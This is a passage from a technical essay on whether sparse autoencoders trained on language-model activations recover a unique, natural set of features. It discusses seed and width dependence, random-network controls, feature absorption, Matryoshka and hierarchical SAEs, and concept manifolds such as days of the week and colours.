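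Whether anything in the data favours one dictionary depends partly on how the analyst measures simplicity. Potts points out that the L1 penalty can be the same whether an SAE encodes a concept in one latent or splits it across several. For example, one latent with activation $a$ gives the same reconstruction and the same penalty as two latents with the same direction and activations of $a/2$ each. Counting active latents instead would favour the single latent.

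Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that sparsity determines a single dictionary under certain conditions. Every activation must be an exact sum of at most $K$ out of $M$ fixed directions, each with a non-negative strength. The directions must be distinct enough for each activation to determine those strengths, and the inputs must be rich, meaning roughly that the directions in every set of $K$ occur together with freely varying strengths. Then only one dictionary with $M$ entries and at most $K$ active at a time reconstructs every activation exactly, apart from the order of its entries. No comparable dictionary can do this with fewer than $K$ active entries, and any dictionary with fewer than $M$ entries needs at least $2K$ active entries for some activations.

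The coloured shapes from earlier show why the richness condition matters. No input is both red and blue, so the inputs are not rich, and the dictionary of nine compounds can use fewer active latents than the dictionary of true features.

Real text also does not meet the condition. If 40 of 10,000 directions are active at a time, there are more than $10^{110}$ possible sets of active directions, far more than any corpus could contain. The theorem concerns all possible inputs, but an SAE trains on a corpus. Potts thinks real settings are unlikely to meet the conditions for a unique solution. Peng and colleagues stress that their theorem does not prove that such directions exist, and acknowledge that a reader might take its strong conclusion as evidence against the starting assumption.

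There is some direct evidence that some sets of learned directions fit the activations better than others. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built new dictionaries of 16,384 latents from the pool. After brief tuning, dictionaries made from the latents most likely to reappear explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Dictionaries made from the least likely latents remained much worse, and random samples from the pool fell in between. These results give no reason to prefer one ordinary dictionary over another, since each contains latents of both sorts.

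The step to the conclusion has a separate problem. Even if training keeps giving different answers, a correct answer may exist. The SAE loss is nonconvex, and a simple nonconvex function shows what this can mean:

$$f(x) = (x^2-1)^2 + 0.1x.$$

Suppose a function has two local minima, one near $x=-1$ with a value of about $-0.1$ and one near $x=1$ with a value of about $0.1$. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves downhill, ends near $x=-1$ if it starts at $-0.5$ and near $x=1$ if it starts at $0.5$. The two runs disagree even though the function has a unique global minimum near $-1$. An analyst could find that minimum by comparing the two values, but with an SAE, every run may have missed the global minimum.

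Gerasimov and colleagues generated synthetic activations from 100 directions they had chosen, then trained SAEs on them from several seeds. The SAEs recovered 80 of the directions almost every time. The other 20, which the researchers had placed in a shared two-dimensional subspace, reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. Both groups were equally real, since the researchers had used both to generate the activations.

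The argument's conclusion therefore depends on a further premise, that if the network had its own dictionary, SAE training would find it from almost any seed. Smith suggested something similar in a comment on his essay. He wrote that stronger versions of the linear representation hypothesis seem to predict a set of true features on which a sufficiently wide or well-tuned SAE should converge, and that he knew of no evidence for such convergence, even in toy models. The synthetic experiment now provides some evidence of convergence, for 80 of 100 directions, but the other 20 show that the premise is not true in general.

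Peng and colleagues give another reason to reject this view. They prove that, under their assumptions and with suitable sparsity, a dictionary too small to hold all the true directions recovers the ones most prevalent in its training data. Different widths and corpora would then produce different dictionaries even if the network had exactly one set of true directions. For two seeds at the same width, the result implies that the dictionaries share a core of directions but may differ in the rest. How often a feature fires is only loosely related to whether it recurs across seeds, which only partly fits this prediction.

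A defender of the argument could instead say that, by definition, no natural basis exists if no fact about the network singles out one dictionary. But showing that there is no such fact requires much more than showing that several dictionaries fit the activations equally well. The relevant facts include the weights and how changing an activation affects later layers, and a standard SAE's loss accounts for neither. Braun and colleagues found that such facts can matter when they trained SAEs to preserve later activations.

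### Readable latents in random networks

People often believe that SAEs find real features because so many latents are readable. They might think that an arbitrary way of dividing up the activations would not produce a latent for Arabic script. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this reasoning on untrained networks.

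The experiments used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and several untrained versions of each. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Another kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and randomised the rest. A third was the original model before any training. The control was the trained model with a fresh random vector for each token every time it occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation in the input.

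For each version, they trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on 100 million tokens and sampled 100 latents per SAE. They scored explanations with Llama 3.1 70B, much as Paulo and Belrose did. The difference was that the model judged whether the marked tokens in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control's scores were close to chance. Standard measures of reconstruction quality were also often similar for trained and randomised models.

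The consequence for a single latent follows from Bayes' rule. Let $L$ mean that a latent reflects something the network learned, and let $s$ mean that its explanation scores well. Then

$$\frac{P(L\mid s)}{P(\neg L\mid s)} = \frac{P(s\mid L)}{P(s\mid \neg L)}\cdot\frac{P(L)}{P(\neg L)}.$$

If, hypothetically, 80% of learned latents and 75% of the others scored well, a good score would make the odds that a latent was learned only 1.07 times as high. This weakens both the case for a natural basis and Paulo and Belrose's argument that any single run misses interpretable features. Some of the latents they found in only one run may be readable for reasons unrelated to what the model learned.

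The result has limits. In the smallest models, trained versions scored better than randomised ones, as Bricken and colleagues had found for a one-layer transformer. Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores do not capture. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in the randomised models latents at every depth tended to respond to one or a few tokens. Such latents are easy to explain because they pick out words in the text. Heap and colleagues suggest that language already has a sparse structure that a random network preserves or even amplifies. A forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, reports second-hand that Adam Karvonen and other researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the method of generating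 explanations.

The "dead salmon" in the title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish because of a statistical error. Gerasimov and colleagues named their own control after it. They trained SAEs from different seeds on a randomly initialised GPT-2, with the same architecture and SAE settings as for the trained model, and compared how often latents reappeared. A large share of the trained model's latents was stable over a wide range of similarity thresholds, but that share fell sharply on the random model, where most latents were unstable. Latents from the random model could still get high explanation scores.

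Stability therefore reveals a difference that readability does not. This is the best evidence in the debate against the idea that dictionaries are merely arbitrary. The SAE design and the text were the same in both cases, so GPT-2's training must contribute to the stable latents. The result also partly answers the worry, raised by Bricken and colleagues' experiment with shuffled weights, that latents recur only because of regularities in the data.

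The collapse is slightly puzzling, because latents that respond to single tokens might seem easy to find again. It may occur because GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, roughly three for every latent in a dictionary of 16,384, so each run could cover or group them differently. The control includes only one architecture, and recurrence alone doesn't show that later layers use the directions.

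Potts describes a similar check for another method, which looks for meaningful directions by swapping parts of the activations between two inputs. This method can also find structure in random networks, but that structure does not generalise to new cases.

### No fact of the matter, or no single purpose

The strong form of scepticism about a natural basis is the claim that there is no fact about which dictionary is the network's own, while the weak form is the claim that the right dictionary depends on the analyst's purpose.

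Seed dependence doesn't establish the strong claim that no natural basis exists. The argument assumes that dictionaries trained with different seeds would agree if there were a natural basis, and that assumption fails in synthetic data. Stability across seeds also collapses on a GPT-2 with random weights, which shows that training a network leaves something in the activations that constrains the dictionary. This counts against the most sweeping version of the claim but doesn't refute the claim outright. The stable latents might be only part of a dictionary, and several complete dictionaries could share them but differ elsewhere, with nothing to favor one over the others.

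The weak claim is easier to support. Smith, again following Dennett, notes that one can predict a calculator's answers by treating it as a system that represents arithmetic, even if it works quite differently inside. Someone repairing the circuit board would need another description.

The preprint *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) shows how much the answer can depend on the task. Enkhbayar tested which latents of one SAE for Pythia 70M help to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. For each of the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 latents, Enkhbayar built a decoy designed to have the same correlations with the other latents but no additional information about the reviews. Enkhbayar then gave a classifier both the latents and the decoys, and scored each latent by the size of its weight minus the size of its decoy's weight. Enkhbayar selected the 129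 latents whose scores were high enough to keep the expected share of false discoveries at or below 10%.

The test cannot show that the other 383 latents are noise or spurious correlations, as Enkhbayar describes them. A latent for French text or closing brackets could be useless for judging a film review and still track something the network represents. The 10% limit is also approximate, because the decoys are built as if latent activations followed a bell curve, whereas SAE latents are zero on most inputs. The test can identify only a set of latents relevant to sentiment in one dictionary, and another task would probably select a different set.

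The weak claim is compatible with a natural basis, because one possible purpose is to describe the variables the network computes with, and a single dictionary could still be the right one for that.

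## The view that the structure is compositional or exists at several scales

A network can have a definite structure without having one natural dictionary. On the compositional view, a network builds complex representations out of simpler parts, and dictionaries of different widths don't contradict each other because they describe this same structure at different levels of detail. A narrow dictionary has room only for broad or common parts, such as "blue" and "square", while a wide one also stores particular combinations, such as a single latent for blue squares.

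Leask and colleagues concluded that SAEs of different sizes offer "varying granularities and compositions of features", though they were unsure whether any canonical units exist. They also cited an early sign of common structure from Bricken and colleagues, who plotted the decoder directions of several dictionaries together in two dimensions and found that latents for related concepts lay in the same regions regardless of dictionary width.

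### Why the best dictionary changes with its width

The earlier example of three colours and three shapes shows that perfect training would not remove width dependence. The nine combined latents have an L1 cost of $\sqrt{2}$ per input, against 2 for the six simple ones, and no dictionary can do better than that. If unit-length directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ with non-negative strengths $f_i$ add up to an activation $\mathbf{x}$, then

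$$\|\mathbf{x}\| = \Big\|\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\| \le \sum_i f_i .$$

The L1 penalty is therefore at least the length of the activation, and it equals that length only if every active latent points in the same direction as the activation. With nine latents, the nine combined directions are the exact solution with the lowest L1 penalty.

Six latents are too few to give each input its own. Six of the nine combined latents can't reconstruct the other three inputs either. Making a blue square from other coloured shapes, for example, would add an unwanted colour or shape that latents can't subtract. An exact dictionary of six must therefore contain directions that the best dictionary of nine lacks, so even an optimiser that always found the global minimum would return different directions at the two widths.

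Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, also attribute width dependence to the standard training objective rather than to the difficulty of optimising it. Their evidence is that split and combined latents become more of a problem as dictionaries grow, although larger SAEs achieve a lower training loss. If training errors were the only cause, better optimisation would make SAEs of different widths agree.

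The same example can produce seed dependence. With a TopK SAE of nine latents and $k=2$, the simple and the combined solutions both have zero loss. Other solutions do too, including the 84 dictionaries made of the six simple latents plus any three of the nine combined ones. Because the loss is the same for all of them, the seed can determine which one a run learns. Two runs that each added three combined latents at random would both have zero loss, but on average they would share only seven of their nine latents, the six simple ones and one combined one.

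A standard similarity test could miss these differences. The combined latent for a blue square has the direction $(\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{s})/\sqrt{2}$, where $\mathbf{b}$ is the direction for blue and $\mathbf{s}$ is the direction for square. Its cosine similarity with each part is $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.707, which just passes the usual threshold of 0.7. A nearest-neighbour comparison of the six simple latents with the nine combined ones would therefore match every latent to a counterpart, even though the two dictionaries have no direction in common. SAE stitching also cannot separate useful additions from redundant ones at this similarity. If blue contributed twice as much as square, the similarities would be 0.89 and 0.45, and the combined latent would look like a copy of "blue".

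### Taking latents apart with meta-SAEs

Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in a real dictionary by treating the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE as data. They trained a second SAE, the meta-SAE, to reconstruct each direction from a few entries of a smaller dictionary. This dictionary had 2,304 entries, called meta-latents, and the meta-SAE used about four of them per direction on average. Because 49,152 directions is a small training set, they went through it 2,000 times. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions.

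This is much more than chance would produce. The best four of 2,304 random directions would account for about 5% of another random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Training those directions would raise that baseline somewhat.

Many of the decompositions make sense. A latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. One for rugby breaks down into sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R, among others. One for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, perhaps because the technology industry is based in California.

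Leask and colleagues tested the decompositions with a multiple-choice task. GPT-4o-mini read the explanations of the meta-latents that were active for a given latent, then chose that latent's explanation from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the task is fairly easy because the four wrong options came from random latents, so knowing only a broad topic, such as sport, would often be enough. The result shows that meta-latents carry information about a latent's topic, but not that the latent is made of them.

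A comparison with a narrower dictionary is better evidence. The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents trained on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest directions from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. That SAE was trained without access to the wide dictionary, so the agreement reflects a real link between the two levels of detail.

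The main objection is that the meta-SAE leaves 45% of the variance unexplained. If the directions have length 1 and average roughly zero, explaining 55% corresponds to a typical cosine similarity of $\sqrt{0.55}$, about 0.74, between a latent and its reconstruction. By the usual test, this would only just count as a match. The parts listed for Einstein also leave out much of what is specific to him, and several would fit Paul Ehrlich, another famous German scientist whose name starts with E. The unexplained part may contain further parts that a larger meta-SAE would find. Or it may be a separate direction for Einstein, which resembles the directions for science and Germany because the network places related concepts near each other. The decoder's geometry is compatible with both explanations.

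Meta-SAEs also do not show that the decomposition has a bottom level. "Scientist" might divide further into "person" and "science". A meta-SAE also has its own width, sparsity and seed, so the parts it finds could depend on the analyst's choices, as latents do. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods identify neither canonical units nor the right dictionary size. They also measured how well the best single latent in each GPT-2 dictionary could classify text from eight datasets, for example by sentiment or language. Accuracy depended on width in a complicated way that differed between datasets, so these tests do not favour one level of detail.

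### When specific latents absorb general ones

Colours and shapes vary independently, but many concepts are nested. For example, every comma is a punctuation mark. Nesting leads to feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific latent activates instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues showed in *A is for Absorption* (2024) that this can occur even when the dictionary has exactly the right number of latents.

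They generated activations from four perpendicular features of strength 1. Feature 0 occurred in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. Then they made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did, still in 5% of inputs. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the direction of the latent for feature 1 became the sum of the directions of features 0 and 1.

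The L1 penalty explains the change. An input with both features has a penalty of 2 if each feature has its own latent and $\sqrt{2}$ if one latent represents their sum. An input with only feature 0 has a penalty of 1 in both cases. Absorption therefore lowers the average penalty by $0.05\,(2-\sqrt{2})$, about 0.03, without harming the reconstruction. If the features were independent, feature 1 would usually occur without feature 0, and a latent for their sum could not reconstruct feature 1 alone. Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss in the nested case.

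This experiment only partly supports the compositional view. It shows that a flat list of latents represents nested concepts badly, but the four features did have definite directions, and the SAE got one of them wrong because doing so lowered its training loss. The result therefore fits at least as well with the view that a real basis exists.

Absorption also occurs in real models. In one Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a latent for tokens starting with S fires on most such tokens but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fires instead. To find where the first-letter information had gone, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the first letter from the activations. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly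 as the main latent, so it contributes about as much of the probe's direction. Switching off the "short" latent affected the model's preference for the right first letter far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from it, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. They probably undercounted it, because their measure counts a case only if the general latent does not activate at all and a single other latent dominates.

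Sparsity can also merge specific latents into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when this becomes cheaper. Suppose that $k$ related concepts are present at once, that each differs from a shared direction by a component of size $\alpha$, and that every active latent costs $\lambda$. Separate latents cost $k\lambda$ and leave no error. A single shared latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared latent is therefore cheaper if

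$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two concepts and about 0.28 for ten. In synthetic data, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings that Zhang and colleagues tested. They also call the switch "absorption", although here the general latent replaces the specific ones. Their result means that changing only the sparsity penalty can move even a perfectly trained SAE between levels of detail.

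### Dictionaries built for several scales

If a flat dictionary distorts a hierarchy, training could allow for several levels from the start. The best-known design is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues train one long dictionary whose first entries must also work as a smaller dictionary on their own. For a set $\mathcal{M}$ of nested widths, the loss is

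$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \big\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}\big\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only. Their main SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had 65,536 latents and smaller nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720.

For the coloured shapes, suppose the nested widths are six and nine and at most two latents can be active. The nine combined latents no longer have zero loss, because the first six cannot reconstruct all nine inputs. A dictionary that starts with the six simple latents reconstructs all nine at both widths. The nested loss therefore favours the simple parts, but it does not determine the last three latents, which could still differ from seed to seed.

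Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduce absorption. At about 40 active latents per token, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs. The Matryoshka SAEs needed an average of one latent per first letter, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAEs. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents had a latent for female words that did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a specific latent for "Lily" and a general latent for female names without such gaps.

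Matryoshka SAE latents also seem less composite. Meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance in the decoder directions of a large Matryoshka SAE, compared with 55% for a BatchTopK SAE of the same width. The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed Gemma's activations slightly less well, explaining 70% of their variance instead of 72%. But on models trained to play board games, where researchers know which features of the board to look for, Matryoshka SAEs did not clearly outperform the other designs.

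The number of levels is also the analyst's choice. With three nested dictionaries instead of five, the SAE preserved the model's predictions better but had more absorption. With ten, it had slightly less absorption, but it preserved the predictions much worse and its latents were less readable. Bussmann and colleagues chose five as a compromise, so these experiments do not show that Gemma itself has five levels.

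Matryoshka training orders latents from general to specific without recording which specific latent belongs to which general one. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build those links into the SAE. Each general latent has a small SAE of its own, which can be active only when the general latent is. The reconstruction is

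$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \Big( z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j + \Pi_j^{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{SAE}_j\big(\Pi_j^{\text{down}}\,\mathbf{x}\big)\Big).$$

Here $z_j$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$ are the activation and direction of general latent $j$. The matrix $\Pi_j^{\text{down}}$ maps the activation vector into a low-dimensional space for that latent, the small SAE selects one specific latent there, and $\Pi_j^{\text{up}}$ maps the result back. This represents "corgi" as "dog" plus whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs.

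On Gemma 2 2B, this design reconstructed activations better than a TopK SAE. One general latent for marriage had specific latents for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. But the design itself imposes the two levels and the rule of one specific latent per active general latent. Muchane and colleagues also added a penalty meant to encourage compositional latents, but say they are unsure whether it does, because it is unclear how to measure compositionality.

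Apparent hierarchies can also be spurious. A common method treats one latent as the parent of another if the first is active almost whenever the second is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that such pairs are often unrelated in meaning. One latent with no clear meaning was active on 20% of tokens, so it counted as the parent of many others. Another latent, for words about time such as "weekdays" and "morning", counted as the parent of one that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". The parent was also weakly active on those words.

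Cao and colleagues therefore add a second requirement. They train a probe to find the direction $\mathbf{d}_c^*$ that best detects when the child latent is active, and score the pair by

$$S = \min\big(\mathbf{d}_c^*\cdot\mathbf{d}_c,\ \mathbf{d}_c^*\cdot\mathbf{d}_p\big),$$

where $\mathbf{d}_c$ and $\mathbf{d}_p$ are the decoder directions of the child and the parent. A high score means that both contribute to representing the child's concept. Their own design, which assigns children to parents during training, produced substantially more pairs that met both requirements on GPT-2 Small than Matryoshka or TopK SAEs did. Some of its pairs still failed the second requirement, and many of its latents were dead. The algorithm also gives more children to parents with a larger accumulated training loss, so the shape of the tree partly reflects how the algorithm shares out latents.

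Another design, the matching pursuit SAE, picks its latents one at a time and had recovered hierarchies well in synthetic data. Cao and colleagues found that on GPT-2 it reconstructed activations best but had more absorption and splitting than a TopK SAE. Success on a synthetic hierarchy is therefore weak evidence that a method will recover one from a language model.

### Whether the hierarchy recurs across seeds

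If the hierarchy belongs to the network, its general levels should recur when researchers retrain the SAE. Very small dictionaries do recur well. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports on an SAE with only 15 latents, trained on sentences from the reasoning of the language model ORZ-7B. Retraining it with five seeds gave an average match of 93.3%, or 14 latents out of 15.

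Peng and colleagues compared seeds at three widths. They also counted "persistent" directions, which have a match in every larger dictionary they trained:

| Width | Active latents | Matched across seeds | Persistent, first seed | Persistent, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 48.8% |

Agreement between seeds falls with width, as the compositional view would predict if the general parts stay the same across seeds while the choice of combinations varies. But the largest dictionary has twice as many active latents and less training per latent, which could also lower agreement. More than half of the directions in the smallest dictionary persist at every larger width, so widening a dictionary does not simply replace general latents with specific ones. The persistence figures are hard to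 compare between rows because a direction from a smaller dictionary has to match in a greater number of larger dictionaries.

HierarchicalTopK was highly stable in the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, which suggests that training for several levels may itself make latents more reproducible. But HierarchicalTopK nests levels of sparsity rather than widths, so the result may not carry over to Matryoshka SAEs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that Matryoshka training does not guarantee the same latents across runs or sparsity levels.

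These comparisons concern individual latents, but for a hierarchy to recur, the links between general and specific latents must recur too. If 87% of the general latents and 54.5% of the specific ones reappeared independently of each other, both members of a pair would reappear only about 47% of the time, and the link between them might still differ. Bussmann and colleagues did not compare seeds, and no published work appears to test the links directly, so it is unclear whether the trees these methods produce are properties of the network or of the training run.

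### Whether an SAE could know the intended parts

The compositional view treats "blue" and "square" as more basic than "blue square". A person who built the data knows this, but an SAE is trained only on the activations, which may not contain enough information to identify the parts.

Even the six simple latents are not the only solution of their kind. Every input has exactly one colour and one shape, so one can add any fixed vector $\mathbf{v}$ to all the colour directions and subtract it from all the shape directions without changing any of the sums:

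$$(\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{v})+(\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{v})=\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{s}.$$

The L1 penalty does not select the intended version. If $\mathbf{v}$ is a fifth of the sum of the three shape directions, the penalty falls from 2 to about 1.91. If colours sometimes appeared without a shape, this shifted version would be ruled out, because its latents could not reconstruct a colour on its own.

Researchers had a similar dispute about a toy experiment that Leask and colleagues cite as support for the idea that sparsity produces combinations. The experimenters used two pairs of features, like two colours and two shapes, and each input had one feature from each pair. A small network compressed them into a plane, with the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. SAEs trained on the plane mostly learned the diagonals, each of which combines a colour and a shape.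 The experimenters saw this as a failure to find the true features.

Critics replied that the SAE had no information about which axes the experimenters intended. In the first version of the experiment, the colour and the shape always had equal strength, so every activation lay on a diagonal, and the diagonals described the data better than the intended axes did. The lead experimenter accepted this criticism, but in the second version, where the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, the SAEs still learned the diagonals.

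The L1 penalty explains the second result too. When both features are present, with strengths $a$ and $b$, the penalty is $a+b$ for latents along the intended axes, which averages 1, and $\sqrt{2}\,\max(a,b)$ for latents along the diagonals, which averages about 0.94. When only one feature is present, the intended axes have the lower average penalty, 0.5 compared with 0.71 for the diagonals. The intended axes therefore have the lower penalty overall once more than about 22% of inputs contain a single feature.

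In another version of the experiment, where 75% of inputs had a single feature, the SAEs found the intended directions more often, but not reliably. At that rate the intended directions clearly give a lower loss, so the remaining failures probably come from training that stopped at a poor solution rather than from the objective.

Whether an SAE can identify the parts thus depends on how often they occur apart. In ordinary text, "German" and "scientist" each appear many times without Einstein, so an SAE has some basis for separating them. Every comma is a punctuation mark, so the activations alone cannot show whether the network represents "comma" as one direction or as "punctuation mark" plus a correction.

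## The view that the natural units are subspaces and curved surfaces

Comparing dictionaries one direction at a time makes sense only if the network represents each feature along a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many concepts instead lie on curved surfaces of a few dimensions, called manifolds. The days of the week, for example, lie roughly on a circle. A circle spans a plane, and a plane has no preferred pair of axes, so two training runs can describe the same circle with different directions and both be correct. On this view, the network's natural units are the surfaces, or the subspaces that contain them, and a single latent is only one of many possible coordinates.

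### Two dictionaries for one plane

Take three unit vectors in a plane, 120° apart. Every point in the plane lies between two neighbouring vectors, so a non-negative amount of each of those two reconstructs it exactly. For a point of length $r$ at an angle $\theta$ from one vector towards the next, the two amounts are

$$\frac{r\sin(120^\circ-\theta)}{\sin 120^\circ} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{r\sin\theta}{\sin 120^\circ}.$$

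Rotating all three vectors by 60° gives a new set that works just as well, because every point also lies between two of the new vectors. For example, the tip of an old vector is the sum of its two new neighbours. If the points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, the average L1 penalty is about 1.65 for both sets. But each new vector is 60° from the nearest old ones, a cosine similarity of 0.5. At the usual threshold of 0.7, the two dictionaries share no latents, even though they span the same plane and reconstruct the same points.

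This example is a worst case. A threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45.6°, so the three vectors would still match after about 76% of random rotations. With four evenly spaced vectors, the nearest one is never more than 45° away, so they match after every rotation. Rotation within a plane can therefore make many matches fail only if few latents cover the plane. Matches fail more easily in larger subspaces. A direction equally close to all $b$ perpendicular axes has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{b}$ with each, which is 0.71 in two dimensions, 0.58 in three and 0.5 in four.

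The plane can also produce width dependence. Three vectors reconstruct every point on the circle, but adding more lowers the average L1 penalty, from 1.65 with three to 1.27 with four, 1.10 with six and 1.02 with twelve. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves a general version of this. The proof starts with $d$ perpendicular latents that span a concept's subspace. An L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$ shrinks each active latent by $\lambda$, which leaves an error of $\lambda$ along each axis. A new unit vector midway between the axes has an inner product of $\lambda\sqrt{d}$ with this error. This exceeds the L1 penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of activation, so adding the vector lowers the loss. An L1 SAE with spare latents can therefore keep dividing one concept, and no width gives the correct number of latents for it.

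The proof does not cover TopK SAEs, but a small $k$ can force a similar division. If only one latent can be active per point, an SAE needs 63 evenly spaced directions to keep the error on a unit circle below 5%. Dalili and Mahdavi show that when fewer latents can be active than the subspace has dimensions, the number of directions needed grows without limit as the tolerated error shrinks.

Dense coverage might also help explain why L1 dictionaries looked so reproducible on GPT-2. The more latents a plane has, the more likely each is to have a match in another run at the 0.7 threshold, whether or not the runs learned the same directions.

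The rotated sets are equally good only if the points have no preferred positions on the circle. Suppose the seven days of the week sit at evenly spaced points and the dictionary has seven latents for them. The L1 penalty is 1 per day if each latent points at a day, and about 1.11 if the latents point midway between days. The loss is therefore lower for the directions that point at days, which correspond to readable concepts. The argument for many equivalent dictionaries is stronger for continuous quantities, such as hue, than for concepts with a few separate values.

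### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues describe an activation as a sum of points from several surfaces:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i\in S} \mathbf{f}_i(m_i), \qquad m_i\in\mathcal{M}_i .$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present in the input, $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the surface for concept $i$, $m_i$ is a position on that surface, and $\mathbf{f}_i$ maps that position into activation space. They call this an additive mixture of manifolds. The usual picture, in which each feature has a direction and a strength, is the special case where every surface is a straight ray. They assume this model so that they can give exact definitions, and do not claim that real networks satisfy it.

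A surface has two relevant dimensions. One is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, which is one for a circle. The other is the dimension of the flat subspace that contains it, which is two for a circle. The second number, $k$, determines how many latents a compact description needs. An SAE captures a surface if one fixed group $S^*$ of at most $k$ latents reconstructs every point on it to within a small error $\varepsilon$:

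$$\Big\|\mathbf{x}_m-\sum_{i\in S^*} z_i(\mathbf{x}_m)\,\mathbf{D}_i\Big\|\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for all } \mathbf{x}_m\in\mathcal{M},$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$ and $\mathbf{D}_i$ its direction. The definition restricts what the group spans and leaves the choice of directions open. It is also slightly optimistic for ordinary SAEs. Their activations cannot be negative, so two latents reach only a wedge of a plane, and a circle centred on the origin needs at least three.

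The alternative to capture is tiling, in which different latents cover different parts of the surface. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms. In shattering, the parts barely overlap, as when each day of the week has its own latent. In dilution, several latents fire at each point and the combination changes gradually along the surface, so the total number of latents is often about ten times the dimension of the subspace. Capture, shattering and dilution can all reconstruct activations well, so we cannot tell from a low reconstruction error which one an SAE has learned.

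### Days and colours in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues looked for such surfaces in a real model, Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote sentence templates that vary one concept at a time and recorded the model's activations on the last token at layer 19. They used 420 sentences about days of the week and roughly 900 that ask for the name of a colour given its hexadecimal code. Principal component analysis showed the days in a circle and the colours on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue and lightness as its coordinates. Temperatures and ages lay along curved lines, and years along a helix.

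They then tested whether position on a surface affects the model's output. For each concept, they averaged the activations within several ranges of values, marked 5 to 10 points between neighbouring averages, and shifted the activation of a base prompt to each point. As they moved along the temperature curve, the probabilities of seven words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly and in the expected order. The same method worked for colours and days.

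The steering test shows that later layers respond to movement along the surface. It doesn't show whether the surface matters beyond the subspace that contains it, because Bhalla and colleagues report no comparison with a path that cuts across the middle of the circle. Dalili and Mahdavi provide better controls for the role of the subspace. In Mistral 7B, they removed the part of the activation that lay in a subspace learned for the calendar months. On prompts where the model predicted a month, the total probability of month names fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing a control subspace left it at 84.7% or more.

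Days, months and colours are favourable cases because people already arrange them in cycles or continuous scales. These experiments don't show what share of a model's features have this form.

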